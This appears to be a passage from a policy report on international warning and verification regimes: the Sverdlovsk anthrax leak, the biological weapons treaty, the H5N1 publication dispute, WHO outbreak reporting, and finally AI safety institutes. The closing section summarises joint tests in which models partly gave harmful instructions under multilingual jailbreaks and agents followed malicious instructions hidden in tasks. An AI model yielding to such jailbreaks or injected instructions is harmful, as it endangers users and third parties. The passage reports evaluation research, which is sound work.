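Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Some lived far from the strip but worked inside it. Beyond the city, animals had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in this direction on Monday 2 April. Several victims were army reservists who had begun a course near the laboratory that day, so the release probably did not happen earlier. Cases caused by bad meat would have clustered among people who shared shops or family meals, and could hardly have formed a straight line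 downwind of a laboratory.

The team published these results in *Science* in 1994, after Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, had confirmed the main point. Yeltsin, the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the outbreak, told a Russian newspaper in May 1992 that the cause was "our military developments".

More people probably died because of the secrecy. Some victims fell ill weeks after breathing in the spores, and antibiotics can prevent the disease if people take them before symptoms appear. A warning on 2 April would have given doctors time to treat people in the strip. Instead, the doctors had to identify the anthrax themselves, and the authorities warned residents about meat.

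No foreign instrument could have detected the Sverdlovsk anthrax release as Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout, within hours, because so little material escaped. Meselson's team estimated that the laboratory might have released less than a gram of spores. Declarations would not have helped much either, even if they had existed in 1979. Form B requires a government to report an unusual outbreak, but the Soviet Union could have used it to repeat its claim that contaminated meat was the cause.

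### What the Soviet declarations left out

Compound 19 was part of the largest biological weapons programme in history. The Soviet Union expanded the programme soon after signing the 1972 treaty, partly through a new organisation called Biopreparat, which officially developed medicines. Estimates of the programme's peak workforce reach about 60,000. Biopreparat built a factory in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, that could have produced hundreds of tonnes of anthrax in wartime.

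Western governments had suspected a Soviet weapons programme but badly underestimated it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. They learned more from him than from all the declarations the Soviet Union had filed over the previous two years and more. Those declarations named some of the military laboratories but did not mention any weapons work.

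Russia admitted in its 1992 declaration that the offensive programme had existed from 1946 until March of that year. This shows that a declaration form can at least give a new government an occasion to tell the truth about its predecessor. But Russia kept its account short and denied that there had been any stockpile, and American and British officials considered the declaration incomplete.

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the United States was also cheating. American officials knew they had closed their offensive programme after President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, but that was hard to prove to people who were hiding their own. In this respect the case fits the security dilemma. But it is doubtful that better information would have stopped the Soviet leaders, because they may have valued the weapons whatever the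 Americans were doing.

### The visits of the 1990s

After Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain pressed Mikhail Gorbachev to end the programme, but did so privately, partly because a public accusation might have weakened him at home. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed them and denied everything, but the experts saw large fermenters and test chambers that made little sense for civilian medicine.

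Soviet experts, including Alibek, made a return visit in December 1991 and saw former American weapons sites that had plainly been out of use for years. Alibek wrote that the trip convinced him the American programme was over, but that his superiors still wanted a report that it was still active. He emigrated to the United States in 1992.

In September 1992 the American, British and Russian governments signed a joint statement that allowed visits to any non-military biological site at any time, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. Visits to military sites would follow once the governments had agreed on rules. During 1993 and 1994 Western experts visited more Russian sites, and Russian experts visited sites including former weapons plants then owned by the American drug company Pfizer.

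The military visits never happened. Russia insisted on equal treatment, so each Western question about a Russian laboratory led to a Russian demand to see something in the West, even though only the Russian side had recently run a huge illegal programme. The Americans and British wanted a full account of that programme, but the Russian officers who would have had to give it had worked in the programme themselves. Russian negotiators also asked for access to Western military facilities in other countries. The talks gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and the main Russian military laboratories, including the one in Yekaterinburg, stayed closed to foreign visitors.

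Funding gave American scientists access to some laboratories that these negotiations had failed to open. Former Biopreparat laboratories needed money, and American scientists worked in several of them for years through the Nunn-Lugar programme and similar schemes. These schemes did not open the military laboratories, which the Russian state still paid for.

### The protocol of 2001

Other members wanted compulsory rules for everyone. At a BWC Special Conference in 1994, many delegations hoped to have a binding agreement ready by 1996, but the negotiations took much longer. An early draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997), the negotiating body, would have required declarations to a new international organisation, but nearly every important phrase was in brackets because it was still in dispute.

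By March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise of more than 200 pages. Governments would have to declare their defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other sites. The new organisation would visit randomly chosen declared sites with two weeks' notice, and the hosts would decide how much the visitors could see. A member that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation, including at an undeclared site.

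On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States would not accept the text and that no redrafting could fix it. He said it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" while doing little to catch cheats.

Drug companies argued that visits could expose trade secrets. Much of a biotechnology firm's value can lie in a particular strain of bacteria or in knowing how to grow it well, and a trained visitor might learn a lot from the equipment or a stray sample. The United States had the largest industry and so the most to lose. Supporters of the protocol replied that hosts could cover equipment and refuse to give samples, and that chemical companies had accepted much tougher inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. Several governments had also held practice visits at biological sites without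 losing secrets.

The concern about defence secrets was harder to answer. A list of the diseases an army is preparing for also shows which ones it is not, and an enemy could choose a weapon accordingly. But secret defence research can look like research on weapons. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb and assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. The government said this work was defensive and legal, but it had not included any of it in its declarations. If a Russian laboratory had done the same, American officials would have had good reason to be alarmed.

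Mahley's third objection was that inspectors would probably find nothing. A government would not declare a secret weapons site, and a small one could pass for a brewery or a vaccine plant. The protocol's supporters said it was never meant to prove innocence, but that regular visits would complicate cheating because a government would have to build separate secret sites or prepare a cover story for every visible one.

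Experience in Iraq supports both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq denied having produced biological weapons. UN inspectors discovered that it had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed, and could not account for some 17 tonnes. In July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced germs for weapons. Inspectors can uncover a biological programme, but in Iraq this took four years, and the inspectors had powers that a defeated country had been forced to accept and that went far beyond anything in Tóth's text.

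Mahley's objections were also hard to meet together, since stronger inspections would have caught more cheating but exposed more secrets. This trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman describe, may well make small biological programmes impossible to police. It is a weaker objection to inspecting a programme like Biopreparat, which had thousands of staff and large factories. Visitors in 1991 became suspicious within days, even though their hosts were trying to mislead them.

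Critics also complained that the United States had spent years weakening the provisions for visits and then rejected the protocol as too weak. In December 2001 it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate. The other members refused, the conference adjourned for a year, and negotiations on the protocol never resumed.

### The working group

BWC members returned to verification in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which its chairman wrote that October, proposed training officials to prepare declarations and letting governments file them in stages. It also proposed reviewing the forms every five years and creating another group to work out verification measures, possibly binding ones. Members could accept all of these proposals without agreeing to allow inspections.

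The group decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the draft, with repeated objections from Russia and Iran. The United States has questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Russia wants the declarations to cover factories that make animal vaccines and military laboratories that a country runs abroad, the latter aimed at the United States. Including the vaccine factories has some merit, because one of the sites that worried Western visitors in 1993, at Pokrov, made animal vaccines. In December 2025 the members' annual meeting opened and closed on the same day after Russian objections over procedure, as CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports.

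The group's session in August 2026 made more progress. On the last morning, the United States and Iran asked for more time to consider the text on declarations, according to a United Nations transcript. They accepted an updated version that afternoon. Members also settled most of the wording on what a verification group would discuss. By the end of the session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026).

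That percentage overstates the progress, because all agreement is provisional until members accept the whole report. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The final session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to settle the rest. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told delegates that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance and that artificial intelligence was making biological weapons easier to obtain, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Any agreement would go to a conference of all members in 2027.

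### Whether to publish the bird flu experiments

Form C of the declarations rests on the idea that published research is reassuring because scientists who publish have less to hide. In 2011 an American advisory board concluded that two papers were too dangerous to publish in full.

The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. It had killed almost 60% of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, although the true death rate was probably lower because doctors miss mild cases. It did not spread easily from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both with American government funding, wanted to know whether it could. Each team produced a virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*.

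In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the US government, asked the journals to publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Officials would pass the details to scientists who needed them, a form of tiered disclosure. The board could not enforce this, but the editors were willing to comply if the government could set up such a system. In January 2012 some 40 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a pause in this kind of experiment. The pause lasted a year.

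The board considered the papers an information hazard because a pandemic could kill millions, the methods might help a hostile government or a skilled terrorist, and no one could undo publication. Fouchier, Kawaoka and many other flu researchers replied that health officials needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild viruses, and that anyone able to repeat the experiments could probably work out the methods without the papers.

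The World Health Organization brought 22 people to Geneva in February 2012 to discuss the papers. They favoured publishing both in full after a delay. Nobody could say who would hold the withheld details, who would qualify to see them, or how to stop hundreds of recipients from passing them on. Countries where the virus was circulating also had a strong claim to the results, since researchers depended on samples from them. But most of the participants were flu researchers or health officials, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, so their conclusion was weak evidence of how security experts would weigh the risk.

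The American board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions of both papers. Fouchier explained that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died, so it was less deadly than earlier reports had suggested. This time the board voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's. One of the six, Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce this result.

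The Dutch government then told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised paper to *Science* in the United States, because European rules on exporting goods that could help to make weapons also cover technical information. He objected that basic research was exempt and threatened to publish without a licence, but then applied for one and received it within days. His employer still challenged the requirement in court and lost in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside because Fouchier had already received his licence, without deciding whether he had needed it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

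No public evidence shows that anyone has misused the papers, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a failed or unfinished attempt would probably stay secret and the necessary skills become more common every year. The benefits of publication are modest. Laboratories now check new H5N1 viruses for the mutations the two teams described, but the same mutation can have different effects in different viruses, so its absence does not prove that a virus is safe.

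The dispute shows how warning people of a danger can conflict with keeping methods from those who would misuse them. Health officials most needed to know that H5N1 might be able to spread between mammals through the air. This could be explained without technical detail, and Fouchier had already announced it at a conference in September 2011. The list of mutations was useful both to people watching for a pandemic and to anyone trying to cause one. Of the three, the laboratory methods were the most useful to someone who wanted to repeat the work and the least useful to health officials.

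The board's plan to separate these kinds of information failed partly because it came late. By the time the board saw the papers, the experiments were complete, reviewers had read the manuscripts, and journalists around the world were writing about them. No government had prepared a way to share the sensitive parts in confidence across borders. The two papers also involved researchers and journals in several countries, each of which could have decided differently. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. When many groups can each act alone, the least cautious one can create the risk for everybody. Wasil and colleagues discuss the problem in connection with AI.

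The United States has since tried to make the decision earlier. In 2014 it stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous, and when it lifted the pause in 2017, it required a special review before funding such work. Such a review can prevent dangerous knowledge from being created, but only in laboratories that seek US government funding.

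## Reporting disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations require governments to report dangerous outbreaks whatever their origin. A new disease can come from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack, but the first sign is usually a group of people with an illness that doctors can't explain. If governments had to report only laboratory accidents, they could wait until they knew the cause, which can take years. Nearly every country has accepted the Regulations, which makes this one of the most widely shared duties to warn other states of a danger that crosses borders.

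Laboratory accidents are part of that danger. In 2004 the virus that causes severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) escaped from a Beijing laboratory that was studying it. Nine people fell ill and one died. The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk in 1979 would probably qualify for notification today too, because they were serious and unusual.

### What governments must report

The current Regulations date from 2005 and came into force in June 2007. Before that, governments had to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) only of cholera, plague and yellow fever.

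Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), each country names an office that WHO can reach at any hour. National officials have 48 hours to assess a report of an urgent event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event qualifies. A single case is enough for smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For anything else, officials go through four questions, which WHO sets out in a flow chart:

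- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a real risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Officials must notify WHO if they answer yes to any two of the four questions, according to training slides from PAHO (2023), WHO's regional office for the Americas. Under the fourth question, a government's expectation that other countries will close their borders counts towards its duty to report, even though it also gives the government a strong reason to stay silent.

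The time limits start only when a report reaches national officials, so a city can delay reporting for weeks without the national government missing a deadline. Politicians may also take part in the decision to notify. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, the notifying office seeks approval from the health ministry even for a disease on the list.

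WHO can act on news stories, rumours or reports from other countries without waiting for a notification, and the government concerned must reply to its questions within 24 hours. The Regulations call this "verification", but it requires only the government's own confirmation of what is happening, not an independent check. Countries must also report cases that travellers bring in from abroad, which makes it harder for the country of origin to hide an outbreak.

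WHO usually doesn't share a government's report with other countries until it declares an international emergency or confirms that the disease has spread across borders. Other governments may then restrict travel and trade more than WHO advises, but they must explain why within 48 hours and choose the least restrictive measure that would work. If they don't, WHO can ask them to reconsider, but it can't punish them or a government that hides an outbreak.

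### The questions applied to La Gloria

In early 2009 a respiratory illness spread through La Gloria, a pig-farming community of about 2,600 people in eastern Mexico. By 6 April officials had counted 444 cases. PAHO's staff noticed reports in the local media and asked Mexico about them, according to the official review of the pandemic that followed, WHO's *Strengthening response to pandemics and other public-health emergencies* (2011). On 12 April Mexico confirmed the outbreak and reported that, by the four questions, it might be an international emergency. Reasonable answers that day would have been:

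| Question | La Gloria, 12 April 2009 |
|---|---|
| Serious? | Yes. About one resident in six had fallen ill |
| Unusual? | Yes. Mexico's flu season should have been ending |
| Risk of international spread? | Unclear, because nobody had identified the cause |
| Risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Possibly, because local media were blaming the pig farms |

Six days later the United States reported that two children in California had caught a new H1N1 influenza virus, later known as swine flu. Two cases would hardly have counted as a serious outbreak, but new types of human influenza are on the list of diseases that countries must always report. Mexico, which could not identify its illness, had reported it on the basis of the questions instead.

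The threshold for notifying WHO is deliberately low. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* tested the questions on a set of disease events and found that they flagged 95.6% of those that mattered internationally and 62% of those that didn't, so only about a third of the flagged events were important. This trade-off is sensible as long as WHO receives few notifications, because missing a pandemic does far more harm than sending an unnecessary message.

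### When silence is cheaper

Malani and Laxminarayan (2007), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, built a model of the choice facing a government that has found an outbreak. If it reports, it gets medical help but also suffers trade and travel bans. In the simplest version it reports only if

S ≤ [p(0) − p(c)] × y

where S is the cost of the bans, p(0) is the chance that the outbreak becomes an epidemic without outside help, p(c) is the chance with help, and y is what an epidemic would cost the country.

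Suppose an epidemic would cost a country $10 billion. Reporting the outbreak would bring foreign help that cuts the probability of an epidemic from 30% to 10%, but also travel and trade bans that cost $3 billion. The help is worth $2 billion, which is less than the bans cost, so the government doesn't report the outbreak. It ignores the harm to other countries, which could be far greater.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that journalists, travellers or foreign laboratories reveal the outbreak anyway, and that if they do, the bans follow but help comes too late.

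| Expected loss, $ billion | Report | Stay silent, no chance of discovery | Stay silent, 50% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bans | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 4.5 |

With these numbers, a state is better off reporting an outbreak than staying silent once the chance of discovery is above one in three. WHO's right to use unofficial reports makes discovery more likely, so it may matter more than the duty to notify.

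Trading partners often ban imports on suspicion alone. In 2005 Vietnam banned poultry from 16 countries because of bird flu. Malani and Laxminarayan found that such bans encourage reporting, even though they look unfair to countries that have reported nothing, because a country already suffering from bans has less to lose by reporting an outbreak.

Their model also suggests that better diagnostic tests can discourage countries from reporting outbreaks. A more accurate test makes a report more alarming and silence more reassuring, so trading partners punish countries more for reporting and less for staying silent. More accurate rumours are less likely to have this effect, because they expose countries that stay silent. The published version, Malani and Laxminarayan's *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (2011), reaches the same conclusions.

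Heavy penalties can even stop a government from looking for outbreaks. In the model, a government that would never report an outbreak gains nothing by finding it. This result depends partly on the assumption that the country can't control an outbreak without outside help, so the effect should be weaker in rich countries. The model also assumes that bans slow the spread of disease. If so, abolishing them would encourage reporting but could lead to more deaths elsewhere.

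### Do penalties discourage reporting?

The penalties for reporting an outbreak can be large. When Peru reported cholera in 1991, its neighbours banned its food, and Peru lost $790 million in food sales and tourism. According to Malani and Laxminarayan, this was far more than the epidemic cost the country in health care and lost work.

The best statistical evidence comes from meningitis in Africa. After an outbreak during the 1987 pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to have a vaccine that cost $55, more than many could afford. Governments had reason to fear that if they reported cases, their own pilgrims would face extra scrutiny. In 1996, after another large outbreak, WHO and its partners began to supply cheap vaccine to countries whose reported cases passed a threshold, so countries could now benefit from reporting.

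Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani (2014), in *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, studied disease reports from 54 African countries. After the Saudi rule, the share of countries reporting meningitis fell by about 5 percentage points a year compared with the earlier trend. Once vaccine supply depended on reporting, the share rose by about 6 percentage points a year compared with the same trend. Reports of measles, which neither policy affected, showed no significant change.

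The drop in reporting was steepest outside the "meningitis belt", the group of countries where large outbreaks are common. Saudi officials would hardly have believed a country in the belt that claimed to have no cases, but other countries could stop reporting cases with less suspicion. This fits the idea that governments hide outbreaks when they don't expect to be caught. However, WHO improved its reporting methods in the 1990s, which may explain some of the later rise. The evidence is also weaker for the penalty than for the reward. When the researchers used measles reports to adjust for general changes in reporting, the fall after the Saudi rule shrank to 3.4 points and was only marginally significant.

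### SARS and swine flu

SARS first appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. China did not report it to WHO until early February 2003 and kept WHO's teams out of Guangdong until April. Under the old Regulations, China had no duty to report a new disease, and Chinese rules treated an epidemic as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. Rumours had circulated online for weeks, but WHO had no right to demand that China respond to them.

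In February an infected doctor from Guangdong stayed at a hotel in Hong Kong and passed the virus to at least 12 other guests, who carried it to several countries. WHO estimated that most of the world's SARS cases could be traced to this one person. The disease killed 774 people. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* cites an estimate that SARS cost the world economy $40 billion, and reports that hotels in China lost 80% of their guests. China's silence about the outbreak delayed its losses but did not prevent them, and probably made them larger.

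Mexico did much better in 2009, although it notified PAHO more than three weeks after its surveillance system noticed an unusual number of flu-like illnesses on 18 March. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* (Katz, 2009) describes the help Mexico received in return. On 25 April, the day WHO declared an international emergency, a team of foreign experts arrived to help with laboratory tests and treatment. WHO also arranged for 489,000 courses of an antiviral drug to go to Mexico and other countries in the region.

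Mexico was also punished. Some countries advised against travel to North America or quarantined North American visitors whether or not they had been near the virus, although WHO had recommended no travel restrictions. According to *Human Mobility Networks, Travel Restrictions, and the Global Spread of 2009 H1N1*, air traffic to and from Mexico fell by about 40%, but the virus still spread quickly around the world. The economists Dunia Rassy and Richard Smith later estimated that Mexico lost about $2.8 billion in tourism over five months.

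The United States had also reported promptly, and it lost pork sales even though cooked pork does not transmit the virus. *From isolation to revival* reports that 17 countries officially or unofficially banned American pork, and China kept its ban until December.

Mexico would have gained little by hiding the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, because the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) was already asking about La Gloria and US laboratories identified the new virus within days. Mexico's prompt reply to PAHO shows that the Regulations can work when an outbreak is likely to be discovered anyway, but not that governments will report outbreaks they could probably hide.

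Reporting generally became faster during these years. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks* measured how far official reports lagged behind unofficial ones, and linked shorter delays to the adoption of the 2005 Regulations and to stronger civil liberties. But much of the improvement came suddenly in 2003, before the new rules existed, so the shock of SARS may explain some of it.

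### Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The Regulations faced their hardest test when Covid-19 appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A Wuhan doctor reports an unusual pneumonia to local health officials |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals internal notices, which leak online |
| 31 December | The commission announces 27 cases, and WHO staff find the announcement on its website |
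| 1 January 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| 3 January | China replies that there are 44 cases |
| 11 January | Scientists in Shanghai publish the virus's genome |
| 13 January | Thailand reports the first confirmed case outside China |
| 20 January | China confirms that the virus spreads between people |
| 23 January | China closes off Wuhan |
| 30 January | WHO declares an international emergency |

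The early-warning system worked in the sense that WHO learned of the outbreak quickly, within about a day of the leak and four days after the doctor's report. With SARS, that took about three months. But WHO found the news itself, and China took about two days to answer WHO's question, though the Regulations required an answer within one.

The information China provided in the period that followed was much worse. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had privately warned colleagues. For more than ten days in January, Wuhan's authorities announced no new cases. Several Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before the genome became public, but the health ministry had told them not to publish without permission. Scientists in Shanghai published anyway, and the authorities closed their laboratory the next day. A government can therefore meet most of its duty to notify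 while withholding the facts that other countries need most, such as whether the disease is contagious.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reported in May 2021. It praised Wuhan's doctors for spotting the disease quickly but found the formal procedures far too slow, and concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency by 22 January. It also criticised the many countries that, despite the warning they got, waited through February to see what would happen. Their inaction weakens the argument that earlier Chinese candour would have prevented the pandemic.

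The speed of China's response to COVID-19 still mattered a great deal. Shengjie Lai and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2020 that China would have had 66% fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its control measures one week earlier, and 95% fewer if it had introduced them three weeks earlier. But three weeks earlier was the beginning of January, when even an honest government would have struggled to justify closing Wuhan, a city of 11 million people.

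Malani and Laxminarayan model a country as a single decision-maker. This doesn't fit Wuhan well, because local officials there feared their superiors at least as much as foreign trade bans. The problem is not unique to China. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, which drew on the experience of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic obstacles below the national level, as well as shortages of staff and laboratory equipment.

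Nobody has established where the virus came from. WHO's scientific advisers reported in June 2025 that most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source, but that they could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not provided the information they requested. The Regulations required China to report the outbreak whatever its source, but gave WHO no power to enter a laboratory and investigate.

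### Southern Africa after Omicron

Scientists in Botswana and South Africa detected a heavily mutated form of the Covid-19 virus in November 2021 and put its genome in a public database. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November.

By then Britain had already decided to stop flights from South Africa and five of its neighbours. Dozens of countries imposed similar bans, some on countries that had not found any cases. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans were "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Tourism businesses there estimated that they lost about a billion rand (some $60 million) in bookings within 48 hours. The bans also delayed deliveries of the chemicals that South African laboratories needed to track the variant.

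The bans came too late to keep Omicron out. Dutch officials soon found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had announced the variant. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December, when the variant was already spreading widely there. South Africa's warning still gave governments a few weeks to speed up booster vaccinations.

South Africa's scientists announced two more variants in the spring of 2022, although the model predicts that the country would be slower to give another warning after getting almost nothing in return for the last one. The scientists routinely published genomes as they found them, and a government can hardly hide what its scientists have already posted online. The bans may have had more effect on countries that were still deciding whether to build sequencing laboratories, but nobody has measured this.

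### Indonesia's virus samples

To make a vaccine, scientists need the virus or its genome, as well as news of the outbreak. Under a system that began in the 1950s, national laboratories send influenza viruses to WHO's partner laboratories, which study them and pass suitable ones to vaccine makers. Around 2010, the national laboratories were sending about 2,000 viruses a year.

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus. By that February the virus had killed 63 people there, more than in any other country. The health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia had provided the sample for free but would have to buy the vaccine, and in a pandemic it might not get any, because rich countries had already ordered most of what the factories could make.

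Critics replied that Indonesia was endangering everyone, including its own people, by making it harder to track the virus. They also argued that it was breaking the new Regulations. But the Regulations require governments to share "public health information", such as laboratory results, and don't clearly require them to hand over samples.

The complaint about vaccines proved justified in the 2009 pandemic. Rich countries bought most of the early supply, and the 78 million doses that WHO distributed to poorer countries mostly arrived after the worst was over. WHO's review of the pandemic urged governments to agree on sharing both viruses and vaccines.

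WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in May 2011. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. Companies that use WHO's laboratory network together pay about half its running costs. Vaccine makers that receive viruses sign contracts promising WHO part of their production in a pandemic, often about a tenth, with some of it free and some at affordable prices. The contracts signed so far should give WHO more than 400 million doses.

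The framework gives governments a reason to share, much as the supply of meningitis vaccine did. But no influenza pandemic has tested it since, and a government with a vaccine factory in its country might block exports when its own citizens are dying. The framework also covers only influenza, so it did not apply to Covid-19.

### The amended rules and the American withdrawal

WHO's members amended the Regulations in June 2024. WHO formally notified governments on 19 September (WHO, 2024), and the changes took effect a year later for most countries. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the new text.

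Officials must now apply the four questions to any cluster of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause, such as the one in Wuhan in December 2019. If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" now tell other countries what it knows; the earlier wording was "may". WHO can also declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm, and must work to remove barriers to vaccines and medicines. A new committee will oversee how governments carry out the rules, but in a "non-punitive" way.

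These changes fall well short of the Independent Panel's recommendation that WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. The amendments somewhat increase the rewards for reporting an outbreak but add little to the consequences of hiding one, and they do not penalise countries that impose needless bans.

The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, arguing that they threatened its sovereignty by giving WHO too much influence over American health policy. The text of the Regulations gives this objection little support, because it defines WHO's recommendations as "non-binding advice". In January 2026 the United States left WHO, whose members are bound by the Regulations unless they opt out, while a non-member must choose to join them. The American departure is a serious loss for a warning system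 that depends on good laboratories, since American scientists identified the 2009 pandemic virus.

### The Pandemic Agreement

WHO's members adopted a separate treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, without the United States. It would extend the exchange of samples for benefits from influenza to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to a fifth of their production of vaccines, tests and treatments, with at least half of that share donated.

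Countries left the details to an annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" and can't sign the agreement until they adopt the annex. They missed their first deadline, the World Health Assembly of May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to help finish the annex.

Negotiators still disagreed in September about basic points, including what a country must do when it detects a dangerous pathogen, which pathogens the system should cover, and which laboratories and genome databases should take part. This account comes from *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), from the Third World Network, which campaigns on behalf of developing countries. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat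 who had helped lead the talks on the main agreement, joined the leadership of the annex talks in November. A two-week session ended on 13 November with a promise to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Genome databases are a hard problem because a company no longer needs a physical sample to design a vaccine. In January 2020 researchers began designing Covid-19 vaccines within days of the genome's publication. If anyone can download a genome anonymously, the country that supplied it is unlikely to get vaccines in return. But if users must first register and accept conditions, scientists may lose time when it matters most. Until countries agree on the terms of access, a government that finds a dangerous new coronavirus has to report it but has no clear duty to share the virus.

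## AI safety institutes and what governments share about advanced models

Governments must report a dangerous new disease to the World Health Organization, but no treaty requires them to report a dangerous new AI model. They may not know about it, because the company that trained a model is the first to learn what it can do. The company may tell its own government or let officials test the model, and that government may then tell others. But the company may say nothing, its government may stop it from talking to foreigners, or the officials who get the information may lack the staff or computers to use it.

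### The network of institutes

In 2023 Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test advanced models, and other governments followed. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025 and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

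The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the work better, since members mostly compare ways of testing models. At their first meeting, they promised to share test results as well as research and tools, but only "as appropriate", so each member decides what to share. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes their main joint product of 2026, a guide for independent testers. The guide covers how to choose a test, get the best performance out of a model, and make results comparable.

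China, the main rival to the United States in AI, is not a member of the network, and neither is India. The network can therefore help friendly governments understand each other's tests, but the United States and China, the two countries most likely to need a warning from each other, have to communicate outside it.

### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint tests. The United States helped run the first but is not named as a participant in the other two.

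| | Late 2024 | June 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | United States, Britain, Singapore | All members except the United States | All members except the United States |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Four models, which the testers did not name |
| Subject | Maths, reading and general knowledge | Harmful requests in ten languages | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking |

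In the first test, the three institutes asked the same model the same questions and recorded every choice they made, such as how much randomness to allow in its answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used this record to discuss how differences in method affected the results.

The second test measured whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that models did slightly worse in other languages, though within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Defences were weakest against "jailbreaks", prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its rules. In some languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, models warned the user that a request was harmful but still gave some of the harmful instructions.

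The third test was of agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, gave two models tasks such as handling a user's files, sometimes with malicious instructions hidden inside. The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the smaller one in about 23%, far below the scores in the earlier test of simple conversation.

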